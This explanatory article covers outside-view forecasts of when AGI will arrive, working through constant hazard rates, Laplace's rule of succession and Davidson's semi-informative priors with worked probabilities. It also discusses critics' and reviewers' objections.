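# Constant hazard rate priors in outside-view forecasts of AGI

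## What does a constant hazard rate imply, and what does Laplace's rule say about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers have pursued it since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. One of the simplest ways to forecast when it will arrive requires almost no knowledge of computers. The forecaster counts the years in which people have tried and failed, assumes that the chance of success was the same each year, and uses this to estimate the chance of success in future years. The unchanging yearly chance is called a constant hazard rate. The resulting forecast is a prior, a starting estimate that other evidence can raise or lower.

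*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives a detailed forecast of this kind. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. So a program that matched a good lawyer at a thousand times the fee would not count.

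Davidson takes what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, forecasting from how similar efforts have gone. The inside view instead considers the details of the case, such as how much computation AGI would need, which problems remain, or how far the best current systems fall short. It uses more evidence, but it goes wrong if the forecaster is mistaken about the steps to AGI. To exclude such details, Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on the size of the research effort, along with the news that AGI does not exist yet. He asks what that person should believe about AGI at the start of 2021.

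### When the hazard is known

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. A newborn's chance of dying at age 100 is small, because few people live that long, but the hazard rate at 100 is large, because it applies only to people who have reached that age.

Suppose the hazard is p in every year. The probability that the event first happens in year n is (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, because it must not happen in the first n − 1 years and then must happen in the next. The waiting time therefore has a geometric distribution, with an average of 1/p years. The probability that the event has not happened after n years is (1 − p)^n.

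In continuous time the same assumption gives an exponential distribution. Write S(t) for the survival function, the chance that the event has not happened by time t, and λ for the hazard per unit of time. Then

S(t) = exp(−λt).

This is a special case of a formula that *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) uses for hazard curves of any shape, in which the probability of survival decays exponentially with the area under the curve. When the hazard rate is constant, that area is λt.

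Waiting times of this sort are memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting doesn't affect the time remaining. If the hazard is 2% a year, the chance of the event within the next ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, both at the start and after 64 years without the event. The median remaining wait is about 34 years from any date before the event occurs. This is why a single half-life can describe a radioactive isotope. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a half-life is the median remaining lifespan from any moment, a property that only an exponential curve has.

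Someone who knew that the hazard rate for AGI was 2% a year would learn nothing about its timing from 64 years of failure.

### When the hazard is constant but unknown

Nobody knows the hazard rate, and that changes the mathematics a good deal. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the hazard is constant but thinks it equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% a year. The forecaster's probability of AGI in the first year is the average of the two, about 5%, which we can call the expected hazard.

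Now twenty years go by without success. The probability of twenty straight failures is 0.9^20, about 0.12, if the true rate is 10%, and 0.999^20, about 0.98, if it is 0.1%. By Bayes' theorem, the forecaster multiplies each starting weight by the matching probability and rescales, which leaves about 11% on the higher rate and 89% on the lower one. The expected hazard is now 0.11 × 10% + 0.89 × 0.1%, or about 1.2%.

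| Failed years | Weight on the 10% rate | Expected hazard for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Whichever of the two rates is true, it is the same in the fiftieth year as in the first. As Ord writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

Reliability engineers, who study how long components last, have long known the result behind this. Frank Proschan gave the standard example in 1963, showing that a mixture of things that each fail at a constant rate has a falling failure rate if their rates differ. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, remarks that people sometimes see this as a paradox, and explains that the weak members of the population tend to fail early, so the strong ones make up a growing share of the survivors.

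AGI is a single event, though, and there is no population of AGI projects with different rates to thin out. The relevant version is in Barlow (1985), *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, where the mixture is over beliefs about the rate. If a lifetime is exponential and its rate is uncertain, the predicted failure rate falls with time, whatever the prior over the rate. If the prior puts all its weight on one rate, the rate is known and the prediction stays constant. Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, give a simpler explanation for separate trials, which is closer to counting years.

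The expected hazard can't fall below the lowest rate the forecaster allows. With two possible rates, it levels off at the smaller one, a limit that also appears in *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015). In the table, the expected hazard is already close to that limit after fifty failures. Ord shows that the decline can continue indefinitely only if the prior includes rates arbitrarily close to zero.

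Whether the hazard rate is known or unknown can make a material difference to AGI forecasts. Davidson compares the two cases for a starting hazard of 1% a year, using a generalised form of Laplace's rule when the rate is unknown. If the 1% is known, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by 2020, is 15%. If it is only the forecaster's initial average, the chance is 8.9%. At a starting hazard of 0.1%, the two chances are almost the same (1.59% and 1.5%), because someone who expected to wait centuries would learn little from 64 years without AGI.

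None of this tests whether the true rate is constant. A similar question about AI agents could be tested because there was data on many tasks. In 2025 Ord suggested that AI agents doing long tasks might fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need. Ord gave up the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a model with one extra parameter, which lets the hazard rise or fall, and found a falling hazard for every AI model in the data. Some doubt remains, because Ord's earlier paper had warned that pooling easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard overall even if the hazard were constant within each task. For AGI, the record is a single unbroken run of failures, and a constant low rate fits it about as well as a rate that has been climbing slowly from almost nothing.

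### Laplace's rule of succession

A serious forecast needs more than two candidate rates. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace let p, the chance of success per trial, take any value from 0 to 1. His prior is uniform, so before any trials p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. A trial is any unit of effort that might have succeeded, such as a year.

If the rate is p, then N failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the flat prior by this gives a curve proportional to (1 − p)^N, which is highest near zero and gets steeper as the failures mount. The area under the curve is 1/(N + 1), so the properly scaled density is (N + 1)(1 − p)^N. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under that density:

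E(p) = ∫₀¹ p (N + 1)(1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2).

With s successes in n trials, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the full derivation. (The shorter account in Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* mistakenly prints the denominator as trials plus one at one point, but the worked numbers around it use plus two.) An easy way to remember the rule is that it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes.

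Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old and counted 1,826,213 sunrises in a row, which puts the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. Critics mocked this figure, but Rathmanner and Hutter note that many of them ignored Laplace's remark that the calculation is only for someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises. Critics also mocked the rule for giving a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man a higher chance, 81/82.

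To apply the rule to AGI, Davidson counts each calendar year from 1957 to 2020 as a failed trial. That makes 64 failures and no successes, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, about 1.5%. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance of getting through all sixteen years to the end of 2036 without AGI is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

since everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. Each further failure trims it. Someone who redid the sum at the start of 2026, with five more failed years on the record, would get 1 − 70/81, a little under 14%.

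The same cancellation gives the median wait. After N failures, the chance of at least k more is (N + 1)/(N + k + 1), which equals one half when k = N + 1. From the end of 2020, the median wait is 65 years, to 2085. The mean wait is infinite because the prior puts enough weight on rates near zero to give the distribution a very long tail.

### Early optimism and the length of a trial

Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which does not look absurd, but it gives implausibly high probabilities when applied from the start of AI research. In 1956, with no failures yet, it gives a probability of 1/2 for the first year and 1 − 1/11, or 91%, for the first ten years. Ambitious research programmes very rarely finish in a year, and anyone in 1956 could have known that without knowing anything about computers.

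Davidson argues that the early optimism persists in the later forecast. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it has not come so far. An outside-view forecaster has another reason for doubt even before the first trial, because big research goals usually take a long time. Including this reason lowers the starting hazard rate and therefore the figure for 2036.

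The problem remains under other priors designed to express ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, also starts at 50% for the first year, but it puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. Its estimate falls faster after failures, so it gives about 11% for AGI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. A forecaster who claims to know nothing still has to choose between two answers that differ by almost a factor of two.

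The rule's forecast also depends on how long a trial is, and nothing about AGI research makes a year the natural unit. The chance of at least one success in m trials is 1 − 1/(m + 1), so the chance of success within ten years is 83% with five two-year trials and 99% with 120 monthly trials.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), written for the research group Epoch AI, explains this fault with an invented example. A region has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. A colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52%. They disagree because they started with different priors without noticing. Before any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, and the second gave it 1/11.

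The repair is to drop trials altogether and let events arrive in continuous time at an unknown rate λ. A prior over λ that stays the same whether the forecaster measures in days or decades must be proportional to 1/λ. For an event that has never happened, this prior turns out to be unusable: it puts so much weight on tiny rates that the event has probability zero of ever occurring. Sevilla and Erdil therefore go back to Laplace's rule and take its limit as the trials become infinitely short. After T years without the event, the chance of t more years without it is

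(1 + t/T)^(−1).

A second derivation, from a weak form of Solomonoff induction (a general theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses), leads to the same formula.

For AGI, T is 64 and t is 16, so the chance of success by 2036 is exactly 20%. The new rule removes the dependence on the time unit but barely changes the forecast, which was 19.8% under Laplace's rule with yearly trials. It is also still optimistic early on. After a single failed year, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second year and a 90% chance over the nine years after the first. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their formula still contains Laplace's imaginary success, and they warn that it gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For those cases, they refer readers to priors that incorporate the extra knowledge.

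### Is 20% too high?

Under Laplace's rule, the median forecast is that a thing will last about as long again as it already has (the mean is infinite). Davidson illustrates how this can go wrong with a new building that has stood for a month. The rule implies a median of about one more month, but we know that buildings usually stand for many years. Davidson concludes that the rule is sound only where a thing's past duration is the main reason to think it will last.

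*Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, an entry on Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, replies briefly that a person estimating how long a building will stand should use the evidence from all the other buildings they know about. If someone had never seen a building, a guess of a month would be wrong but reasonable, because any other method would also go wrong with so little data.

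That seems fair as a defence of Laplace, who said much the same about the sunrise, but it is a weaker defence of using his rule to forecast AGI. Both sides agree that knowledge of other buildings should override the rule, and AGI has comparable cases too. Researchers in many scientific fields have set themselves very hard goals, and there are records of how long those goals took to reach. These cases resemble AGI much less closely than one office block resembles another, but they are enough to rule out a 50% chance of AGI in the first year.

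The forecaster Nuño Sempere was less sure that Laplace's answer needed correcting. In March 2021, in comments on the forum version of Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Sempere asked why 20% was too high. The people at Dartmouth had been "gloriously optimistic", so perhaps a high starting probability was reasonable for 1956. The length of a trial hardly matters once decades have passed. And if AGI can be ruled out until 2028, Laplace's rule gives only about 10% by 2036, close to Davidson's central estimate of 8%.

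The last comparison is wrong. Davidson replied that the 8% assumes only that there was no AGI by the end of 2020, and that also assuming none through 2028 would lower the figure to about 4%, less than half of Laplace's. On Dartmouth, Davidson doubted that the participants would have put 50% on success within a year, and thought they would have been wrong if they had. Even in a list of unusually quick and dramatic technical advances that excluded the many failed projects, the average time to reach the milestone was more than fifty years.

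Davidson agreed with Sempere about the length of a trial, but added that the unit stops mattering only once enough time has passed for the rule to imply that AGI has almost certainly arrived already. This is the most damaging point in the exchange, because in 1956 Laplace's rule gave a 64/65 chance (more than 98%) that AGI would exist by the end of 2020. A forecaster who believed that and then saw 64 years of failure should question the prior as well as the value of p.

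Davidson considers a forecaster who initially puts 20% on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The failures since 1956 are so surprising under Laplace's rule that nearly all the weight moves to "impossible" by 2020. Davidson puts that weight at 92% and the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1.6%, though exact calculation gives about 94% and 1.1%. If the chance for the first year is 1% instead of 50%, the failures are less surprising. The weight on "impossible" then rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is higher, at 6.3%.

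Sempere also raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that Davidson may have counted the same evidence twice. Davidson lowers the starting hazard because AGI is a "highly ambitious" goal, then lowers the expected hazard again for the 64 failures. But perhaps people only know that AGI is so ambitious because 65 years of work have not produced it. Davidson answered that the description would have been apt in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour, and that the comparisons with past technologies gave little support for a starting hazard above 2% a year. But Davidson also allowed that knowing about the failures may have influenced the choice of range, in which case the range is too low.

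## How does Davidson's semi-informative prior reach its probabilities?

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, but replaces the flat prior over p with one that reflects how long ambitious research tends to take. The forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 may therefore use general knowledge, such as that science and engineering have a good record over recent centuries, that a serious academic field has made AGI one of its aims, and that AGI would change society enormously. The forecaster may not use evidence about AI itself, including researchers' timelines and even the modest inference that AGI won't arrive in the next two years because current systems fall well short of it.

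The forecaster isn't strictly isolated, because Davidson also lets them know that most experts consider AGI feasible in principle, citing a 2017 survey.

### The four inputs and the update

The forecaster chooses four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that probability as failures accumulate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, and the trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt. For now, a trial is a calendar year and the count starts in 1956, as it did for Laplace's rule.

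The prior over p is a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Laplace's flat prior has α = β = 1. The parameters α and β act like counts of imaginary successes and failures seen before the first real trial, which is why Davidson calls α the number of virtual successes. The probability of success on the first real trial is the share of successes among these imaginary trials, α/(α + β), which Davidson writes as 1/γ.

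After n real failures the density picks up a factor of (1 − p)^n. That turns β into β + n and leaves α alone, so the expected hazard becomes

E(p) = α/(α + β + n) = 1/(γ + n/α).

In the last denominator, γ is the forecaster's starting value and n/α is the amount the failures have added. Each failed year adds 1 to the denominator with one virtual success, and 2 with half a virtual success.

Most of Davidson's calculations use α = 1, which makes the arithmetic easy. The chance that the next trial fails is then (γ − 1 + n)/(γ + n), the chance that the one after it also fails is (γ + n)/(γ + n + 1), and the terms cancel as they did under Laplace's rule. The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

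k/(γ − 1 + n + k).

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. By the end of 2020, 64 yearly trials had failed and 16 remained through the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 16/179, or 8.9%, and Laplace's 1/2 gives 16/81, or 19.8%.

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures with ten years left, and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominator stays the same because each failed year moves from k to n, so the probability drops by 1/379 with each one.

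### Why not a known rate?

As α grows, n/α shrinks towards zero and E(p) approaches 1/γ for any number of failures. In that limit, the forecaster knows the hazard rate. Taking the limit raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.2% when 1/γ is 1/300, compared with a rise from 8.9% to 15% when 1/γ is 1/100.

Davidson rejects this limit with an extreme case. Suppose that people worked on AGI for 10,000 years and never built it. A forecaster who was certain that the annual hazard was 1/300 would still give the next year a chance of 1/300, even though so many failures in a row would have a probability of about three in a quadrillion at that hazard. With one virtual success, the estimate would have fallen to 1/10,300. The choice matters much less for the actual record, because 64 failures in a row had an 81% chance at a hazard of 1/300.

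A very low α, the number of virtual successes, makes the estimate fall too quickly after failures. If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees fifty failures, which had about a 60% chance of happening, 0.1 virtual successes would lower the estimate to 1/600. That would suit a task known to be either very easy or nearly hopeless, because a beta distribution with so low an α puts most of its probability near 0 and 1, but Davidson sees no reason to think of AGI that way. With ten virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1/105 after fifty failures and 1/110 after a hundred. With one, it falls to 1/150 and then 1/200, which Davidson finds about right.

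Davidson chooses α by eye, and says so. The choice is partly guided by a principle that Davidson credits to two reviewers of the report, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. AGI loosely resembles several groups of past projects that differ a good deal, so α should be low. If it closely resembled one group of projects that were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty and use a high α. Davidson settles on a range of 0.5 to 1. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 cuts the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 6.4% if it is 1/100.

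### Where the 1/300 comes from

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looks at four reference classes, groups of past cases that AGI resembles in some respect.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 (conservative) and 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
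| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson gives the most weight to the class based on research fields because they often achieve their goals. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, but by 1945 there was an atomic bomb. Davidson lists eleven such successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so the conservative estimate allows only a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. The floor of 1/3000 corresponds to a 3% chance within a century. In the report's shorter summary, Davidson raises the floor to 1/1000, arguing that AGI deserves at least a 5% chance in its first fifty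 years.

The transformative class instead gives an upper bound. Davidson counts two technological developments that changed society as much as AGI might, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Davidson assumes that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Progress is far faster now than in antiquity, so the yearly chance is now much higher than two events in ten thousand years would suggest. The resulting estimates for 1957 run from 1/40 to 1/130, depending on how one measures progress. AGI is only one of the developments that might come next, so its own chance should be lower. Counting only one of the two revolutions would halve the bound.

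The third class is a check on the method. If AGI gets a decent probability because it is the goal of a research field, other technologies with that status should get one too, and the forecaster could end up predicting implausibly many breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that there are ten such projects and expects them to produce less than half a success in total over ten years. The ceiling of 1/100 comes from this expectation. But by the short formula, ten new projects at 1/100 would yield about 0.9 successes in a decade, so the ceiling needs a further assumption, such as a long record of failure for each project.

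For mathematical conjectures, Davidson uses the research group AI Impacts' finding that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. Of his four reference classes, this one has the best data but is the least similar to AGI.

Davidson uses no formula to combine the classes. The range of 1/1000 to 1/100 roughly follows the floor from the research fields and the ceilings from the next two classes, and 1/300 is near its middle on a logarithmic scale. Davidson says a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who took the ancient ambitions seriously would get a much lower number. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter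 but left that for future work, so the report doesn't show whether forecasts of this kind are well calibrated.

With calendar-year trials, the preferred range gives between 1.5% and 9% for AGI by 2036, and between 7% and 33% by 2100. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the framework in diagrams, gives the best-guess first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip: 4% is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise that forecast to 15%.)

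### Averaging over several rules

Davidson's headline probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, about twice the result when each trial is a calendar year and the first-trial probability is 1/300. The increase comes mostly from other definitions of a trial. The central estimate for 2036 is 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in computing power. These estimates are higher because research effort and computing power have both been growing fast. The 15% estimate also includes a late start-time, which receives half the weight.

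Davidson combines forecasts from different sets of inputs, treating each full set as a rule. Each rule gets a starting weight based on how plausible it would have seemed before any failures. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards the rules that gave a higher probability of no AGI by 2020. For example, two calendar-year rules might start with equal weight, one with an initial annual chance of AGI of 1/100 and the other with 1/1000. They gave probabilities of 61% and 94% to no AGI by 2020, so their weights become 39% and 61%. The combined probability of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal.

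Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but then found that leaving them fixed leads to contradictions. For example, a button might either make a sound on half of all presses or never make one, with a 50% chance of each. A forecaster with fixed weights gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of silence through three presses is 0.75³, or 42%. This contradicts the 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, because a button that is always silent is also silent for the first three presses.

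One of the rules is that AGI is impossible. It gets 10% in the central estimate, and its share grows with each failure. The remaining inputs look like this:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Share of rules with a late start-time | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
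| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. They affect near-term probabilities more than long-term ones. Calendar years alone, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, give an 18% chance of AGI by 2100. The mixture adds only two percentage points to that, but it doubles the probability for 2036.

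A single average also doesn't show how much the rules disagree. A forecaster whose rules all gave 8% would report the same number as one whose rules were split evenly between 1% and 15%. Someone who maximises expected utility can ignore the difference, but a more cautious person who wants to avoid the worst regrets might act differently in the two cases.

For readers who thought in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away, Davidson suggests also conditioning on no AGI by 2025. This lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, which implies that the model had put over two-fifths of the 8% into the first five of the sixteen years. Davidson lists excessive near-term probabilities among the framework's weaknesses. The 4.6% estimate is now more relevant for anyone who thinks that no system met the definition of AGI by the end of 2025.

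### How much does past failure count?

Davidson concludes that researchers' long failure to build AGI, which people often cite as evidence that it is far off, can't justify a probability much below 5% that it will arrive by 2036. In his view, anyone with a lower figure must have thought AGI very hard from the beginning or must be relying on evidence that the framework leaves out.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the short formula gives a 5.1% (16/315) chance of AGI in the first sixteen years of research. After 64 failures, the chance for the next sixteen years is 4.2%, less than one percentage point lower. Failures reduce the estimate more when the first-trial probability is higher. If the annual rate were known to be 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 28%, but starting at 1/50 and updating on the 64 failures gives 12%.

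How much an earlier start date lowers the forecast depends on how the early years are weighted. If every year since 5000 BC counts as one failed trial, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work, the forecast is about 0.2% for any first-trial probability in the range. But a year in the Bronze Age offered a much smaller chance of building AGI than 1990 did. When Davidson weights the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia count as between 139 and 220 modern trials. Even Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 then gives a forecast of 5% to 7%, and 1/100 gives 4% to 5%.

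The claim depends on Davidson's other choices. With 0.1 virtual successes, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives only 2.0%, and the failures cause most of the fall. They also explain why the earlier example, which mixed Laplace's rule with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, ended up near 1%. Both cases need a prior that Davidson has reasons to reject. Past failure seems to be weak evidence for someone who expected a long wait, but potentially strong evidence for someone who expected AGI either soon or never.

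Davidson also claims that the first-trial probability matters more than any other input, which is clearly right when trials are calendar years. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast for 2036 by six, whereas moving the start-time from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8% with a first-trial probability of 1/300. When the first-trial probability is small, the forecast is nearly proportional to it, so a threefold error in estimating it from the reference classes causes a nearly threefold error in the forecast. The definition of a trial is the next most important input. Counting trials by computing power raises the central estimate from 4% to about 10%, and the late start-time accounts for most of the further rise to 15%.

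### Objections from reviewers and readers

Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the report before publication, begins *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. The complaint has some merit here. The table of final inputs shows 30% on computing power, but only an appendix shows that half of that 30% belongs to one rule, based on an estimate of all the computation in the evolution of the brain.

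A commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the framework "useless". The commenter could accept a series of trials as a rough model, but denied that there is a clear-cut "first trial" or that it could have a sensible probability.

The framework does not need a particular trial length, because the first-trial probability can be restated as a median wait. When α = 1 and the first-trial probability is 1/γ, the chance of success within the first γ − 1 trials is exactly 50%. With yearly trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means a median wait of 299 years from 1956. Suppose the forecaster wants a 10% chance of AGI in the first twenty years. That requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials, or 1/2161 with monthly trials. Both give a median wait of 180 years and identical forecasts for every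 later date. This also fixes a fault in Laplace's rule, which made its early forecasts depend on the unit of time. The remaining part of the objection is the doubt that anyone in 1956 could have had a sensible median for AGI.

The commenter also disliked letting one number govern every later trial. Davidson takes up a similar objection, that AI research is not really a series of independent trials with the same chance of success, and answers it at greater length in a reply to Hájek and Strasser. Davidson grants that the assumption is false, and argues that one can forget about trials and treat the result as a direct statement of belief about how many years AGI will take. With α = 1, the probability that AGI first arrives in year n is

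(γ − 1)/((γ + n − 2)(γ + n − 1)).

This falls from the first year onwards. Seen from 1956, then, the single likeliest year for AGI was 1957, which Davidson concedes is unrealistic.

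## Should the hazard rise with research effort and compute?

Perhaps ten people were working on AI in 1956, and about 22,400 published AI research in 2019. A year with thousands of researchers and far more powerful computers seems like it should count for more, but a forecast that counts calendar years treats 1957 and 2019 as equally good attempts at AGI.

A forecaster can accept this and keep the constant chance of success, by attaching it to research input instead of to the calendar. Let λ be the small chance of success per trial and x(t) the number of trials in year t. The yearly hazard is then

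h(t) = λx(t),

and the chance of still having no AGI is exp(−λN), where N is the total number of trials so far. If the number of trials per year doubles, the yearly hazard doubles, although the chance per trial is the same as before. The short formula from the previous section still works, with trials in place of years. What remains is to decide what a trial is, and the answers differ a great deal.

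### Three ways to count research

The simplest choice is to count every researcher-year as a trial, so ten thousand researchers produce ten thousand trials a year. For any fixed λ, an exponentially growing field has an exponentially growing hazard. If λ is unknown, the number of past failures grows as fast as the number of new trials. If total researcher-years grow by 11% a year, then once the total is large, the short formula gives a constant chance of success in the next year of about 0.11/1.11, or 10%. Davidson objects that a forecaster who had watched a million years of growing effort fail would be as hopeful about the next year as ever. Seen from 1956, this definition also makes AGI much more likely to arrive after about fifty years than after thirty or seventy, which is more precision than a deeply uncertain person should claim.

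In a gentler version, the number of trials each year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers that year. The yearly count then rises linearly when the number of researchers grows exponentially. Davidson finds the resulting curves plausible but sees no simple link between this definition and any theory of how research works.

The definition he prefers counts each 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 takes 70 trials, and so does going from 100,000 to 200,000. A field that grows at 11% a year completes about ten trials a year, whatever its size. If the field grew equally fast in 1957 and 2019, both years contain the same number of trials, because each 1% rise took far more work in 2019.

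The justification comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology, Ȧ the rate at which it rises, r the number of researchers and δ a positive constant. Then

Ȧ = δrA^φ.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present work. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, ideas are getting harder to find. Dividing by A^φ and integrating over time gives

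A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR,

where R is the total of researcher-years so far. If φ is below 1, this means A = kR^m, with k constant and m = 1/(1−φ). A 1% rise in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. With φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2 and the rise in A is 2.01%. Now assume that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% rise in R must then have a constant chance too.

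There is decent evidence that φ is below 1. If it were 1, a growing research workforce would make technology grow ever faster. But during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly steady rate.

The assumption about A is much more subjective. Davidson doesn't know to within several orders of magnitude how much research AGI needs, and he thinks successive 1% improvements seem to bring similar amounts of qualitative progress. A critic could instead say that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances of producing AGI. With φ = 0, that brings back researcher-year trials, and with φ = 0.5, the hazard rises even faster. Since A has no agreed unit, it is hard to see what data would settle the disagreement. Davidson also concedes that many people may have entered AI because earlier research went well, which would be a reason to think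 AGI more likely that none of the three definitions takes into account.

### From 4% to 15%

To make a forecast, Davidson has to convert research growth into equivalent calendar years. The number of US researchers grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so he counts growth of that size as one trial, with the usual first-trial probability of 1/300. His preferred growth figure for AI is 11% a year, from a count of papers. That gives ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or about 2.5 trials a year, which makes 159 failures by the end of 2020 and 40 more trials by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% if each calendar year counts as one trial. (His summary miscalculates 11/4 as 3.75 trials a year instead of 2.75.) Other sources put the field's growth between 3% and 21% a year, which would give forecasts from 3.2% to 11%.

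For compute, a trial is a 20% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson derives the 20% from an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about 5.5 times while total research roughly doubled. So Davidson treats 1% more research as worth 5% more compute, which makes 4% growth in research equivalent to 20% growth in compute. He admits that this uses a fact about AI that his isolated forecaster shouldn't have.

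The count starts from what one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million, and a dollar bought 10^11 times as much computation. The total increase is a factor of 4.6 × 10^17, and

ln(4.6 × 10^17)/ln 1.2 ≈ 223 trials.

Davidson assumes that computation becomes another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest run then costs $100 million, there will have been 42 more trials, and the chance of AGI is 42/(299 + 223 + 42), about 7.5%. If it costs $100 billion, there will have been 80 more trials, and the chance is 80/602, or 13%. The full report gives 7% and 13%. Its lower figure is smaller because it treats a trial as five compounded 4.3% increases in compute, or about 23%, instead of a 20% increase.

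These two cases average about 10%. The central estimate of 15% comes from mixing in three other rules:

| Rule for compute | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compared with compute | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform distribution | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

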